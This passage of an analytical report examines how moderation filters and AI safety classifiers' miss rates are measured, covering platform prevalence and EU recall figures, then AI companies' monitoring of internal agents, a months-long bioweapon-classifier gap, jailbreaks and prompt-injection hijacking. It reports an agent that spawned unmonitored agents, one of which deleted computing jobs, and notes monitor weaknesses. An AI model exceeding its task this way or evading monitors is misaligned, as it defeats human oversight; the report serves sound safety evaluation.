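Snap's figures are harder to interpret because its report gives no sampling method. It puts the violative view rate for terrorism at 0.00003%, or three views in ten million. Estimating that rate to within 20% from a simple random sample would take about 320 million labels. Snap might use weighted sampling, as Pinterest does, or it might count only views of items it later took action on, which would leave out every violation it never found. It describes the rate as the share of views of content "found to violate" its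 guidelines, which could mean either. Snap also reports a rate of 0.0003% for what it calls severe harms, which is lower than its 0.00105% for child sexual exploitation alone. Either the "severe" category excludes some of that content or one of the figures is wrong.

Comparing companies can lead to opposite conclusions depending on the metric. For hate speech, Snap's proactive rate of 2% looks far worse than Facebook's 97% in 2021, but its prevalence of 0.00018% is almost 280 times lower than Facebook's 0.05%. The two companies have different products, rules and possibly methods, so neither comparison shows which filter missed more.

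### Turning prevalence into a miss rate

If prevalence is the share of remaining items that are harmful, an analyst can convert it to a miss rate in the same way as the false omission rate from a random audit. The analyst multiplies prevalence by the number of remaining items to get the number of misses, then divides that number by the sum of misses and correct removals. Wei and colleagues speculate that large companies already make a similar calculation internally, since they know both prevalence and the number of removals.

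Outsiders usually lack some of the inputs. Meta describes the number of items that people post on Facebook and Instagram only as hundreds of billions a quarter. To find the number of correct removals, an analyst must multiply removals by precision, and Meta's headline precision figures, about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram, combine many policies. Precision for hate speech could be much lower than for spam. (Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company estimates precision from samples of content on which it has already acted, so the figure does not cover misses.)

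Measuring prevalence in views adds another unknown:

misses = prevalence × total views / average views per missed item

Platforms rarely publish the average number of views per missed item, and assuming that missed items draw as many views as other items can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose the invented service had a billion views in the month, or about 100 per item, and its filter blocks everything it flags before publication. In the earlier example, ten of the 4,000 missed items drew 40,000 views each and the others drew 10 each, for a total of 439,900 views and a prevalence of 0.044%. Dividing that total by 100 views per item gives about 4,400 misses, which is close to the true 4,000 only by luck. If the filter had caught the ten popular items, prevalence would be 0.004%, and the same calculation would give about 400 misses and a miss rate of 6%. The filter would actually have missed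 3,990 items, a miss rate of 40%.

Calculating the whole miss rate in views would not avoid this problem, because the denominator should include the views that the 6,000 blocked items would have drawn if the filter had let them through, and nobody observed those views. The blocked items had no actual views, so counting them as zeros would make the miss rate 100%.

| Views each blocked item would have drawn | Harmful views prevented | Share of harmful views missed |
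|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60,000 | 88% |
| 100 | 600,000 | 42% |
| 1,000 | 6,000,000 | 7% |

The filter, the traffic and the published prevalence are the same in every row. A company could estimate the missing number from similar items that got through, or by logging the filter's verdicts on a small random share of traffic without acting on them. The first method could be inaccurate if blocked items are more popular than those that got through, and the second exposes people to harm.

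Items that the filter catches after publication cause a smaller distortion. If the invented service's 6,000 caught items each drew 20 views before removal, prevalence would rise from 0.044% to 0.056%, even though the filter missed no additional items.

### Changes in rules and labels

A platform can lower its measured miss rate by permitting content that its filter tends to miss. Suppose the invented service drops a rule that covers 2,500 of its 10,000 harmful items, and the filter had caught only 500 of those. The service now counts 7,500 items as harmful, of which the filter catches 5,500 and misses 2,000. The miss rate falls from 40% to 27%, and prevalence among the items left up after filtering halves to 0.02%, even though people post the same content as before.

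In January 2025, Meta loosened its hate speech policies, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*, and began to rely more on user reports and less on proactive enforcement, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*. Looser rules tend to lower measured prevalence, while less proactive enforcement tends to raise it. Meta's first figures after the changes showed fewer removals and half as many mistakes. The company described prevalence as largely unchanged for most kinds of content, but violent content and bullying had become more common on Facebook.

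Stable prevalence under new rules could therefore hide a rise in content that the old rules banned. Meta could find out by labelling the same samples under both sets of rules, much as Pinterest relabels its gold set after a policy change.

Stricter rules can raise the violative view rate. YouTube tightened its rules on online gambling in early 2025, and Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* attributes a slight rise in the rate to this change.

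Changes in labelling can also change the figures, even when the rules stay the same. At the end of 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose by roughly 50%, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the rise to better training and procedures for the reviewers who label its samples. It had explained a rise in violent content on Facebook similarly in *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024). In both cases, the earlier figures were presumably too low because reviewers had overlooked violations.

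Meta announced in March 2026 that it would start using AI to measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. In the next report, the prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta attributes the drop to language models it had deployed to close gaps in enforcement. That may be right, but a new way of labelling the samples could also have lowered the figure. Meta would need to label the same samples with both the old and new methods to separate the two effects.

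### What EU law means by "accuracy"

Article 15(1)(e) of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Most report once a year, but platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU report every six months and must break the indicators down by official language.

Wei and colleagues argue that "accuracy" here should mean precision and recall. Literal accuracy is high for almost any filter when harm is rare, so they look for a better reading in a related law, the EU's AI Act. The expert guidelines that inspired the act say accuracy may not be the best measure for every application, and mention false positives and false negatives as alternatives.

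Wei and colleagues then connect each measure to a right that the Digital Services Act is meant to protect. Precision reflects how well a platform respects freedom of expression, since wrongful removals interfere with it. When a platform misses illegal hate speech, it fails to protect people from discrimination, and recall reflects that failure. A single summary score would hide which right a platform had sacrificed. Companies also have a right to conduct business, so the cost of measuring recall must be proportionate, and they propose stratified sampling to reduce it.

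The legal argument is stronger for hate speech than for spam or nudity, because missed spam and nudity usually have little to do with discrimination. The statistical objection to literal accuracy applies to all three.

When Wei and colleagues wrote their paper, the Commission's preparatory document specified only an "accuracy rate" and an "error rate". The final templates, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), require platforms to report accuracy, precision and recall, and to describe how they calculated these figures. Platforms must also give a measure of users' exposure to illegal or banned content, such as its share of views, and, where applicable, estimate how many views such content draws before they act. That estimate could help an analyst remove late detections from prevalence, but it does not show how many views the filter prevented.

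The templates include recall "for automatically removed content", which is hard to interpret. Removed content contains no misses, so a platform has to add harmful items from another source, and its choice of source can determine the result. If the invented service estimated its misses from a random sample of passed items, it would report a recall of 60%. If it counted only the harmful items it knew about, it would report 95%. And if its software automatically removed only 1,500 harmful items and sent the other 4,500 to moderators, it could report a recall of 15% for automated removal.

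### The recall figures for late 2025

The first reports under the new templates cover the second half of 2025. Trujillo and colleagues collected the overall figures for eight platforms. The last column below follows from the other three and is not in their paper.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Harmful share of the items tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | under 1% |
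| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | impossible |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | about 96% |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | about 75% |
| YouTube (user content) | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | about 1% |

For each harmful item in a test, a filter makes on average (1 − recall) misses and recall × (1 − precision) / precision false alarms. The share of all tested items that the filter gets wrong is 1 − accuracy, so

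harmful share = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision]

If TikTok's three figures describe the same items, then about 964 of every 1,000 items tested were harmful. The software caught 904 of these and missed 60. It also wrongly flagged 22 harmless items and correctly passed 14. About four fifths of the passed items were therefore harmful, a far higher share than in ordinary traffic. Most of the passed items probably entered the test because moderators or users had already found them. TikTok's recall of 94% would then leave out any harmful content that nobody found, like the 95% that the invented service gets by counting only known violations. The results for Pinterest and X also suggest that these platforms did not test their filters on ordinary traffic.

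Snapchat's precision, recall and accuracy figures cannot all come from the same set of items. Given the reported precision and recall, accuracy would have to be at least about 0.88, even allowing for rounding, but Snap reported 0.84. Snap may have averaged the three measures over different classifiers or countries. Other platforms may have done the same, so the last column is only a rough guide.

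Facebook's recall of 52% is among the lowest in the table, but it may be among the more realistic because its harmful share, below 1%, is consistent with a random sample of ordinary posts. YouTube's harmful share is also low, but its recall of 0.15% is too low to describe all of its moderation. YouTube may have counted only the removals that software made without human help. Regulators who ranked the platforms by recall could reward those that searched least thoroughly for their own misses.

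Language breakdowns could show where filters are weakest, but few platforms provided them properly. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages, and LinkedIn covered 22. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

### What auditors check

Independent auditors can confirm that a company followed its own method without testing whether the method detects the content that filters miss. Facebook hired the accounting firm EY to assess its enforcement figures, including prevalence and the proactive rate. The assessment, published with Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022), concluded that the figures for the last quarter of 2021 were fairly stated according to the specified criteria, which is useful evidence against simple misreporting.

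Auditors also assess the largest platforms each year under the Digital Services Act. These audits and the platforms' own risk assessments compare the companies' work with the risks named in the law. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, caution that the documents do not address whether the companies keep users safe. An auditor can find a platform non-compliant without estimating an error rate. For example, FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, after the site again refused to introduce age checks for all visitors.

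A favourable audit therefore does not mean that anyone labelled a random sample of the content the filter passed. To test a reported recall, an auditor would have to draw such a sample from the platform's logs, or at least check how the platform drew its own. Claims in the risk assessments have the same gap. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically, but Scott and Jahangir note that it was unclear whether these were all the AI-generated videos on the platform.

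### Campaign groups' samples

Campaign groups look for harmful content where they expect to find it. In June 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) published counts of abusive Facebook comments aimed at US lawmakers before and after Meta's policy change. Threats of violence rose from 1,800 to 7,600 and hateful comments from 6,900 to over 30,000, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct "did not increase throughout 2025", The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reports.

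Meta's and CCDH's figures could both be right. With hundreds of billions of new items a quarter, 30,000 comments would change Meta's overall prevalence only if an enormous number of people saw them. Meta also measures prevalence against its current, looser rules. CCDH's figures are strong evidence that more abuse aimed at lawmakers stayed online, but they do not give a miss rate, because an outside group generally cannot count the comments that Meta removed. The number of abusive comments could also have risen partly because people wrote more of them.

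The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, tested how Instagram handles user reports. In January and February 2026, its researchers reported 150 accounts and 103 posts that they judged to break the rules. Instagram removed 11 of the accounts and 8 of the posts, or 7.5% of the total, according to Israel National News. In 20 cases, it replied that it lacked the capacity to review the report. The sample included only content that was still online when the researchers found it, so it excluded harmful content that Instagram's filter had already removed. The result measures how Instagram responded to reports, and only for the kinds of extremist content that the ADL chose.

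### Simulated searches

Another approach is to search a platform as a user would and count the harmful results. TrustLab, a company that has monitored platforms for an EU code of practice, hires people to search for sensitive topics from new accounts. It then calculates the share of the top five results that are harmful, which it calls *discoverability*.

Resnick, Wu and Park (2023), in *Assessment of Discoverability Metrics for Harmful Content*, examined this method at TrustLab's request and with its funding. They found that the choice of searches could greatly affect the result. Searching for an extremist slogan imitates a user who wants harmful content, while searching for immigration news imitates one who might come across it by accident. TrustLab cannot draw a random sample of real searches because it has no access to the platforms' search logs. Its new accounts may also get different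 results than established users do, since platforms personalise what they show.

Changes over time can be misleading too. If the monitor adds topics when their results are unusually harmful, it will tend to catch each topic near its peak, and discoverability will then fall even if the platform does nothing. Resnick and colleagues therefore recommend choosing topics by popularity. They also warn that a platform might improve its score without improving what real users see, by cleaning up the results for the searches it expects the monitor to run.

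A discoverability score measures how much harmful content appears in the results of certain searches. Even a perfect score would not be a miss rate, because it leaves out the content that the filter removed and the content that those searches did not return.

### Why an overturn rate is not a miss rate

Appeals cover an even narrower set of cases, because someone has to disagree with a decision and then challenge it. Snap received about 472,000 appeals against account locks in the second half of 2025 and reinstated 7% of the accounts. The share was 23% for spam but under 3% for sexual content. These appeals concern wrongful enforcement, so they cannot reveal harmful content that Snap left alone.

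The Digital Services Act also lets people challenge a platform's refusal to remove something they reported. If the platform's internal review does not satisfy them, they can go to an independent dispute body such as Appeals Centre Europe. These cases can include real misses, but only ones that somebody saw, reported and appealed.

Suppose the invented service's moderators leave up 700 reported items, and 50 of the people who reported them appeal to a dispute body. The body rules that 30 of those items broke the policy, so its overturn rate is 60%. If another 200 people complain to the body about harmless posts, the overturn rate falls to 12%, but the filter still misses the same 4,000 items.

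## What AI companies report about misses by their safety classifiers

AI companies describe their safeguards mainly in *system cards*, which accompany new models and give their safety test results, and *risk reports*, which cover all of a company's models and the measures meant to keep them from causing a catastrophe. These documents, along with research papers and blog posts, contain four kinds of figures relevant to misses: recall on a prepared test set, the share of live traffic that a classifier flags, red-team test results, and estimates of how common a certain kind of conversation is. None of the examples below is a miss rate for live traffic.

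### Test sets, flag rates and red teams

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Sonnet 5 covers tests in which the company sends the model harmful requests, singly or over several turns, and checks the responses. As in any seeding test, the results depend on which requests the testers wrote. They also differ from a classifier's recall, because a classifier may miss a request that the model then refuses, or stop an answer that the model would have given. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, so a language model, unlike a spam filter, could refuse more often in a test than outside it, though the company had seen only modest effects of this kind on behaviour.

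Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes tests of the monitors that check the work of AI agents inside the company. A language model reads the agents' records and marks suspicious actions, and a second stage then removes likely false alarms before people review the rest. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a critical commentary, thezvi (2026) points out that the second stage cut false alarms about 185-fold but in two cases also discarded most of the true detections. If the first stage of such a system caught 90% of bad actions and the second kept 40% of those, the two together would catch only 36%, so publishing only the first stage's recall would overstate how much the system catches.

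Flag rates, such as the 0.05% from Anthropic's shadow deployment, come from live traffic but leave out every miss. Case studies have the same gap. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes misuse the company found between December 2025 and August 2026. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that, in one case, the company's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic cautions that the report's cases are its most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. They are useful for learning what attackers try, but they can't be used to estimate how many attackers went unnoticed.

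Anthropic's 2025 case on biological weapons relied heavily on human red-teaming. It also drew on automated tests, a bug bounty and trials of how fast the company could respond to a new *jailbreak*, a method of getting past a model's safeguards. According to thezvi, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. A few months with few reports from the bug bounty are therefore weak evidence that few jailbreaks remain.

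### How common sensitive conversations are

OpenAI came closer to measuring live traffic in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025. With clinicians' help, it wrote detailed guides describing certain worrying conversations and good and bad replies to them, then estimated how often such conversations occur.

| Possible sign | Users in a given week | Messages |
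|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

For suicide, the user figure counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people.

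OpenAI warned that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the numbers considerably. For example, a detector that wrongly marked one ordinary message in 10,000 would produce a rate of 0.01% even if no user had psychosis or mania. The user figures are even more sensitive to such errors, because one wrongly marked message may be enough to count a person. If people send 50 messages a week and the detector errs on one in 100,000, it will wrongly mark about 0.05% of users, which is most of the reported 0.07%.

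Calculating a miss rate also requires a failure rate, in addition to prevalence. A person in crisis has broken no rule, so a failure here means a bad reply from the model. OpenAI reported that an update to its model cut undesired replies in these areas by 65% to 80%. Of the companies' figures here, this comes closest to measuring misses in live traffic, but it is a relative change. A 70% fall could be from 50% to 15%, or from 1% to 0.3%. At the published rate, 500,000 out of a billion messages would show suicidal signs, and the updated model would answer 75,000 of them badly in the first case and 1,500 in the second. Even the definition of a bad reply is loose, since the clinicians who judged replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

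### Monitoring a known share of the traffic

Unlike the other figures, those from Anthropic's checks on its own AI agents come with a stated sampling rate. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary on that report, lists the rates for the more thorough of the two monitors. The last column below follows from these rates.

| Traffic inside the company | Share checked | Cases that each detection represents |
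|---|---|---|
| Potentially serious actions by common coding agents | 25% | 4 |
| Other automated traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | 500 |
| All other traffic | 0.02%, not consistently | about 5,000 |

If the selection is random, Anthropic could estimate how many bad actions took place by weighting each confirmed detection by the last column, as Pinterest does with its samples. The estimate would be rough, because one detection in the 0.2% sample implies about 500 cases, with a 95% interval from about 13 to 2,800. If ten bad actions occurred in that traffic, the sample would have about a 2% chance of including any of them.

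Weighting can't help with traffic that has no chance of being selected, and some of Anthropic's agents fall outside its monitoring. In one incident, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other unmonitored agents, and one of those deleted many computing jobs. Anthropic learned of the agents because of the deletion. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

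### Eleven months without biological classifiers

A much larger gap in coverage affected the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic disclosed it in the August report, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives the details. From May 2025, when the company first deployed models with these classifiers, until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms. Contractors use these platforms to chat with models and rate their answers, which helps the company improve the models. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges.

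The cause was a software flag meant only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so the company had no record of what the classifiers would have caught. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted these contractors, but many had no screening that could have stopped even someone with a basic technical education who wanted to build a known type of weapon.

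Testing the classifier could not have revealed the gap, because its recall on the traffic it screened had not changed. It did not screen the contractors' traffic, so its recall there was zero. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), published while the gap was still open, rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". Anthropic now writes that it had not considered the human feedback platforms in that assessment, and it has raised the February rating to low.

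To find out what had happened in those months, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message the contractors had sent and flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same systems | 757 | not stated |
| Deliberate red-team exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
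| Everything else | 62 | 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, but they did find a handful of conversations that were potentially *dual-use*, meaning the information could serve both legitimate research and weapons work. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

The red-team transcripts are a weaker part of the review than the 62. If a random sample of 30 of the 378 transcripts contains nothing of concern, as many as 34 of the 378 could still contain something concerning, at 95% confidence. Reading more of them might not have settled the matter, because red-teamers are paid to write harmful requests, and a threat actor's real questions would have looked like part of the job. According to The Next Web, the report concedes in a footnote that before April 2026 a threat actor could probably have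 got a job with one of the vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough.

### What the scan can rule out

The scan also had a miss rate, but The Next Web gives no figure for it and mentions no human check of a random sample of the exchanges that the scan did not flag. The Next Web describes the model as reading what the contractors wrote, so the scan could also have missed an innocent-looking question that drew a dangerous answer.

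Closing this gap by random sampling alone would have taken too much staff time. If staff had read 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged exchanges and found nothing harmful, then by the rule of three, up to 0.1% of all unflagged exchanges, or about 133,000, could still be harmful. To bring that limit below 100, staff would have to read about 4 million exchanges and find nothing harmful. At half a minute each, that is 33,000 hours, or about 17 years of work for one person.

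Sampling people instead of exchanges doesn't reduce the amount of reading. If the concern is a contractor who sought help over many weeks, staff could read the full records of randomly chosen contractors. To show that fewer than 100 of the 50,000 were misusing the models, they would have to read about 1,500 records and find no misuse. The average contractor had about 2,700 exchanges, so they would again have to read about 4 million exchanges.

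A scan with a known recall would be far more powerful. If there are k harmful conversations and the scan catches each with probability r, the chance that it catches none is (1 − r)ᵏ. If the scan finds nothing, the upper limit on k is the largest value for which this chance is at least 5%.

| Scan's recall | Harmful conversations that could remain |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | 298 |

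Even a scan that catches only one harmful conversation in ten would therefore give a tighter limit than 4 million human labels. This is the best defence of what Anthropic did, and it makes the missing recall figure more important. (The table leaves out the red-team transcripts, and it assumes that staff recognised real misuse in the 62 and were right not to count the dual-use conversations.)

Anthropic could have estimated the scan's recall with little extra work, because the traffic from part of those months already included conversations in which contractors deliberately asked for harmful biological content. If, say, the company's records showed 450 such conversations and the scan had flagged 378 of them, its recall on that kind of request would be 84%.

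That figure would apply to real misuse only if real misuse resembled the red-teamers' requests. The formula also assumes that the scan's misses are independent. A contractor who hid a weapons project behind ordinary vaccine questions might have escaped the scan every time, and the limit for that kind of conversation could be far above one or four. Sonnet 5 may also miss some of the same misuse as the models and classifiers it was standing in for, since they all come from the same company. The scan is good evidence against blatant misuse on any scale, but much weaker evidence against disguised misuse.

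### Why companies argue from red-teaming and layers

When one successful attack could be a catastrophe, no affordable audit of live traffic can show that no attack has succeeded. Companies therefore argue that an attacker would be unlikely to succeed. Anthropic judges that Sonnet 5 poses a low but not negligible risk of helping with known types of weapon. It bases this judgement on a combination of safeguards: the classifiers, controls on who may use the model without the classifiers, a bug bounty, intelligence on attackers, rapid responses to jailbreaks and protection against theft of the model.

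The argument is convenient, but it also has merit. A miss rate is an average over all harmful requests, most of which presumably come from people who could never build a weapon. A classifier could stop 99% of harmful requests and still fail against the one group capable of building one. That group would look for a way past the classifier and keep using it, as red-teamers do, rather than send a random selection of harmful requests. If skilled testers with money at stake need weeks to find a method that works, a less skilled attacker will probably give up or take long enough to attract attention.

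A filter with a poor miss rate could still give good protection against long projects, because each harmful exchange is another chance to flag the user. Anthropic argues that meaningful help with a biological weapon would take sustained contact over weeks, not a handful of exchanges. Suppose a project needs 20 harmful exchanges and the filter misses 40% of such exchanges, as the filter at the invented service does. If the filter's decisions are independent, the chance that it misses all 20 is 0.4²⁰, or about one in 90 million. A single flag could lead the company to close the account.

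The calculation does not hold if the attacker has a *universal jailbreak*, one method that works on nearly every request, because then all 20 exchanges succeed together. Bug bounties reward universal methods for this reason, and Anthropic explained in February that it searches for universal jailbreaks already in wide circulation for the same reason.

Three layers of safeguards that each miss 20% of attempts would together miss 0.8% if they failed independently. Safeguards did not fail independently in the eleven-month gap, because one flag removed both the blocking and the records that later review depends on. It did so for a group of people whom the vendors had barely screened. Red-teamers who attack a classifier can't discover that some traffic never reaches it. thezvi remarks that if someone got past Anthropic's classifiers, there is a good chance that the person went around them rather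 than through them. Anthropic wrote that the discovery makes it more likely that other unknown gaps of this kind exist.

thezvi also disputes the premise about sustained contact. An attacker who has solved most of the problem may be stuck on one obstacle, and a single conversation could remove it. The sum with 20 exchanges would then become a sum with one, and the chance of getting through would be the ordinary 40%.

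Anthropic sometimes cites the absence of known misuse as evidence. Some of its agents run without the biological classifiers, and an attacker might hijack one with a prompt injection hidden in something the agent reads. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, anyone who could do this reliably would already be using it to get free computing for ordinary tasks, a far easier and more profitable crime, and no large operation like this is known. This is sensible evidence against an easy, widespread method, but it tells us little about a rare and careful one, and it depends on someone noticing the theft.

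### How privacy limits audits

To audit the exchanges a classifier let through, staff must read what people told a chatbot, including business secrets and details about illnesses. Some customers have agreements that the AI company will keep none of their data, so auditors have no logs of their traffic to sample. If harmful content is more common in that traffic, an audit of the rest can badly underestimate how much the classifier misses.

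Suppose that a tenth of the invented service's traffic comes from customers of this kind and contains 2,500 of the 4,000 misses. The service still knows of its 6,000 correct flags, because it keeps flagged items for review. A perfect audit of the other nine tenths would find 1,500 misses. Scaling that up to all the traffic would give about 1,670 misses and a miss rate of 22%, when the true rate is 40%. Misses could be concentrated like this because an attacker who knew which accounts left no records would have a reason to prefer them.

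Keeping data only briefly also limits what a company can reconstruct after a failure. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. If that limit had applied to its contractors' transcripts, a scan in April 2026 could have covered only about the last tenth of the eleven months.

The company has a different reason for wanting 30 days of retention. Some harm shows only across many requests, because each step of a hacking campaign or a weapons project may look harmless alone. Anthropic has seen attackers use stolen accounts or access keys against the customers who owned them, and it caught several of these attacks only by comparing requests over time. Without retention, neither the classifier nor the auditor can make that comparison. But customers who chose a service because it stored nothing would lose the protection they chose it for, and *Anthropic's August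 2026 Risk Report* suggests that heavily regulated ones may leave.

A company could compromise by having a second model judge each exchange as it happens and storing only the verdict. This would cover all customers without anybody reading their conversations. However, people could not check the model's mistakes on that traffic, so the company would have to measure its error rates on other customers' data and assume they apply, which is risky when harm is rare. The company could instead ask some customers for permission to review a random sample, but people planning a crime would presumably refuse.

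### The case for and against publishing miss rates

Two companies' figures are comparable only if they measure the same thing. A useful report on a safeguard would state which policy it enforces, which traffic it covers, whether the unit is a message, a conversation or a user, and how the company looked for harm among the items that passed. It would also give a separate figure for coverage. Anthropic, for example, monitors for chemical weapons risks more broadly but uses blocking classifiers only for high-priority content with no legitimate use, so recall on that content would not describe chemical misuse in general.

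The main objection to publishing details about misses is that they help attackers. Anthropic disclosed that its monitoring of internal agents has weaknesses, including simple ways to switch it off, but described them only in an unpublished version of its report. It wanted to keep the descriptions out of search engines and future models' training data. An attacker could also use a table of miss rates by language and topic to choose which language to write in. An overall rate reveals much less, and an attacker can already learn whether a particular request gets through by sending it.

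Companies that search harder for their own misses can also look worse when they publish the results, as with the social platforms' recall figures. Anthropic's disclosure brought it unflattering headlines, and The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. The others may have had no such gap, or they may never have checked. Requiring every company to audit a random sample by the same method would reduce this disadvantage but not remove it, because users and the prevalence of harmful content differ between services.

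A single number could also create false confidence. If a company caught 99% of harmful biology requests, the public might take this as a measure of safety from biological weapons, even though the remaining 1% could include the only dangerous request of the year. This is a good reason to publish an interval and the definition of a harmful request along with the rate, but not to withhold the rate, because readers would then have to rely on refusal rates and counts of blocked attacks, which mislead more easily.

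Outside reviewers could see the sensitive details without making them public. In early 2026, a staff member from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed. A reviewer with similar access could draw a random sample of passed exchanges, check the labels and publish only the overall result. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can request an outside review of the risk reports but did not request one for August.
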